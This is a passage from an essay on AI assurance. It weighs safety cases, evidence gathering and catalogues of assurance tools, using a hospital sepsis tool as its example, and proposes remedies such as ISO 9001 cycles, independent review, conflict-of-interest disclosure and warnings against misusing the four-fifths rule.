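People who write safety cases already face a similar temptation to favour evidence that a system is safe, because that is what they set out to show. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take this risk of confirmation bias seriously in their 2021 paper *Safety Cases*. They reject as false another common criticism, that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development.

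Five years later, Habli and two co-authors found that much of the work on frontier AI does leave the argument until the end. Feakins and colleagues compare it with aerospace, where engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument. By analogy, a case for the sepsis tool based only on test results would omit how the vendor chose the training data and why it chose its alert threshold.

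Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin with hazards. Developers identify what could cause harm, try to eliminate it or reduce the risk, record the remaining risk and who accepts it, and include all of this in the argument. A catalogue is much less dangerous when developers start this way, because they already know what they need to find out when they consult it.

The alignment researcher Greenblatt takes nearly the opposite view. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. He has a point, since a team that has not committed to a conclusion has less reason to explain away a bad result. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case also involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

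Before running a test, the hospital should choose a question, such as whether the tool misses too many patients on immune-suppressing drugs, but leave the answer open. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Collecting artefacts from a catalogue without a question satisfies neither side. It can still be useful for exploration, as when a SHAP plot reveals an unexpected input, provided the hospital then tests the finding.

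Catalogues have probably not caused much of this problem so far. Feakins and colleagues don't trace the weaknesses they criticise to any catalogue, and the main pressure to make the safety argument late probably comes from product launch dates. Safety engineers have had a similar resource, published argument patterns, for decades. Habli and colleagues note that very few organisations have reported reusing each other's patterns, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Catalogues of techniques may likewise have done little to improve assurance or to create false confidence.

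A catalogue might help teams write better safety cases without making any patient safer, because the evidence that safety cases improve safety is weak. Habli and colleagues found that it consists largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. They add that most safety activities have the same problem, since accidents are rare and no company will build a system twice to compare two methods. They therefore suggest comparing safety cases with other approaches that compete for the same money, such as detailed standards.

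They also suggest studying how a safety case might help. Writing one may, for example, make engineers understand their system better, a benefit that automation could remove. If so, a hospital that copied a ready-made argument from a catalogue would save time but might lose much of the value of writing its own.

### Which remedies would help?

If an expert needed two days to vet each of the OECD's 939 tools, reviewing the whole catalogue once would take one person more than eight years. Kaye and Dixon suggest that developers and publishers adopt the cycle of planning, testing, checking and improving in ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. They also recommend trying to make tools fail, as researchers have already done with SHAP and LIME. This should reveal technical faults, but ISO 9001 defines quality as fulfilling requirements, and software that calculates the four-fifths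 ratio correctly could fulfil its requirements and still be wrong for a hospital.

Independent review could cost less if it focused on entries that people had complained about. Responsible Ai UK proposes organisations that check the providers of assurance, and monitoring similar to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medical products. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital misled by a fairness score may never find out, whereas a patient usually notices a side effect such as a rash. Reports would have to come mostly from researchers and from reviewers who reject evidence, so a reviewer who rejects a SHAP plot in an assurance case should tell the catalogue's maintainers why.

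Rules on **conflicts of interest** would address a different problem. VentureBeat, a technology news site, points out that Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the tools in the review and also build many of the systems that such tools measure. Kaye and Dixon want every entry to disclose funding and affiliations, and those who compile catalogues should do the same. The British government first developed its portfolio with techUK, a trade association whose members sell some of the products in it, and DSIT wants the assurance market to grow to more than £6.53 billion by 2035. Disclosure would give readers a reason to look for independent evidence, but it would not have exposed the problem with Aequitas, which came from a university.

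Published warnings would most directly address misuse of the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon recommend that documentation state the contexts in which people should and should not use a method. One sentence would be enough, such as "Do not use this where a fair system would select groups at different rates." An expert could write such warnings for the three fairness packages in a day, without vetting the other 900 or so tools. Some readers would ignore the warnings, but a reviewer could cite them when rejecting the resulting evidence.

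A warning on a catalogue entry would not stop a team from trying ten suitable metrics and reporting only the one with the best result. To prevent that, a regulator or hospital board would have to ask when the team chose its metric and require the results for every metric it tried.
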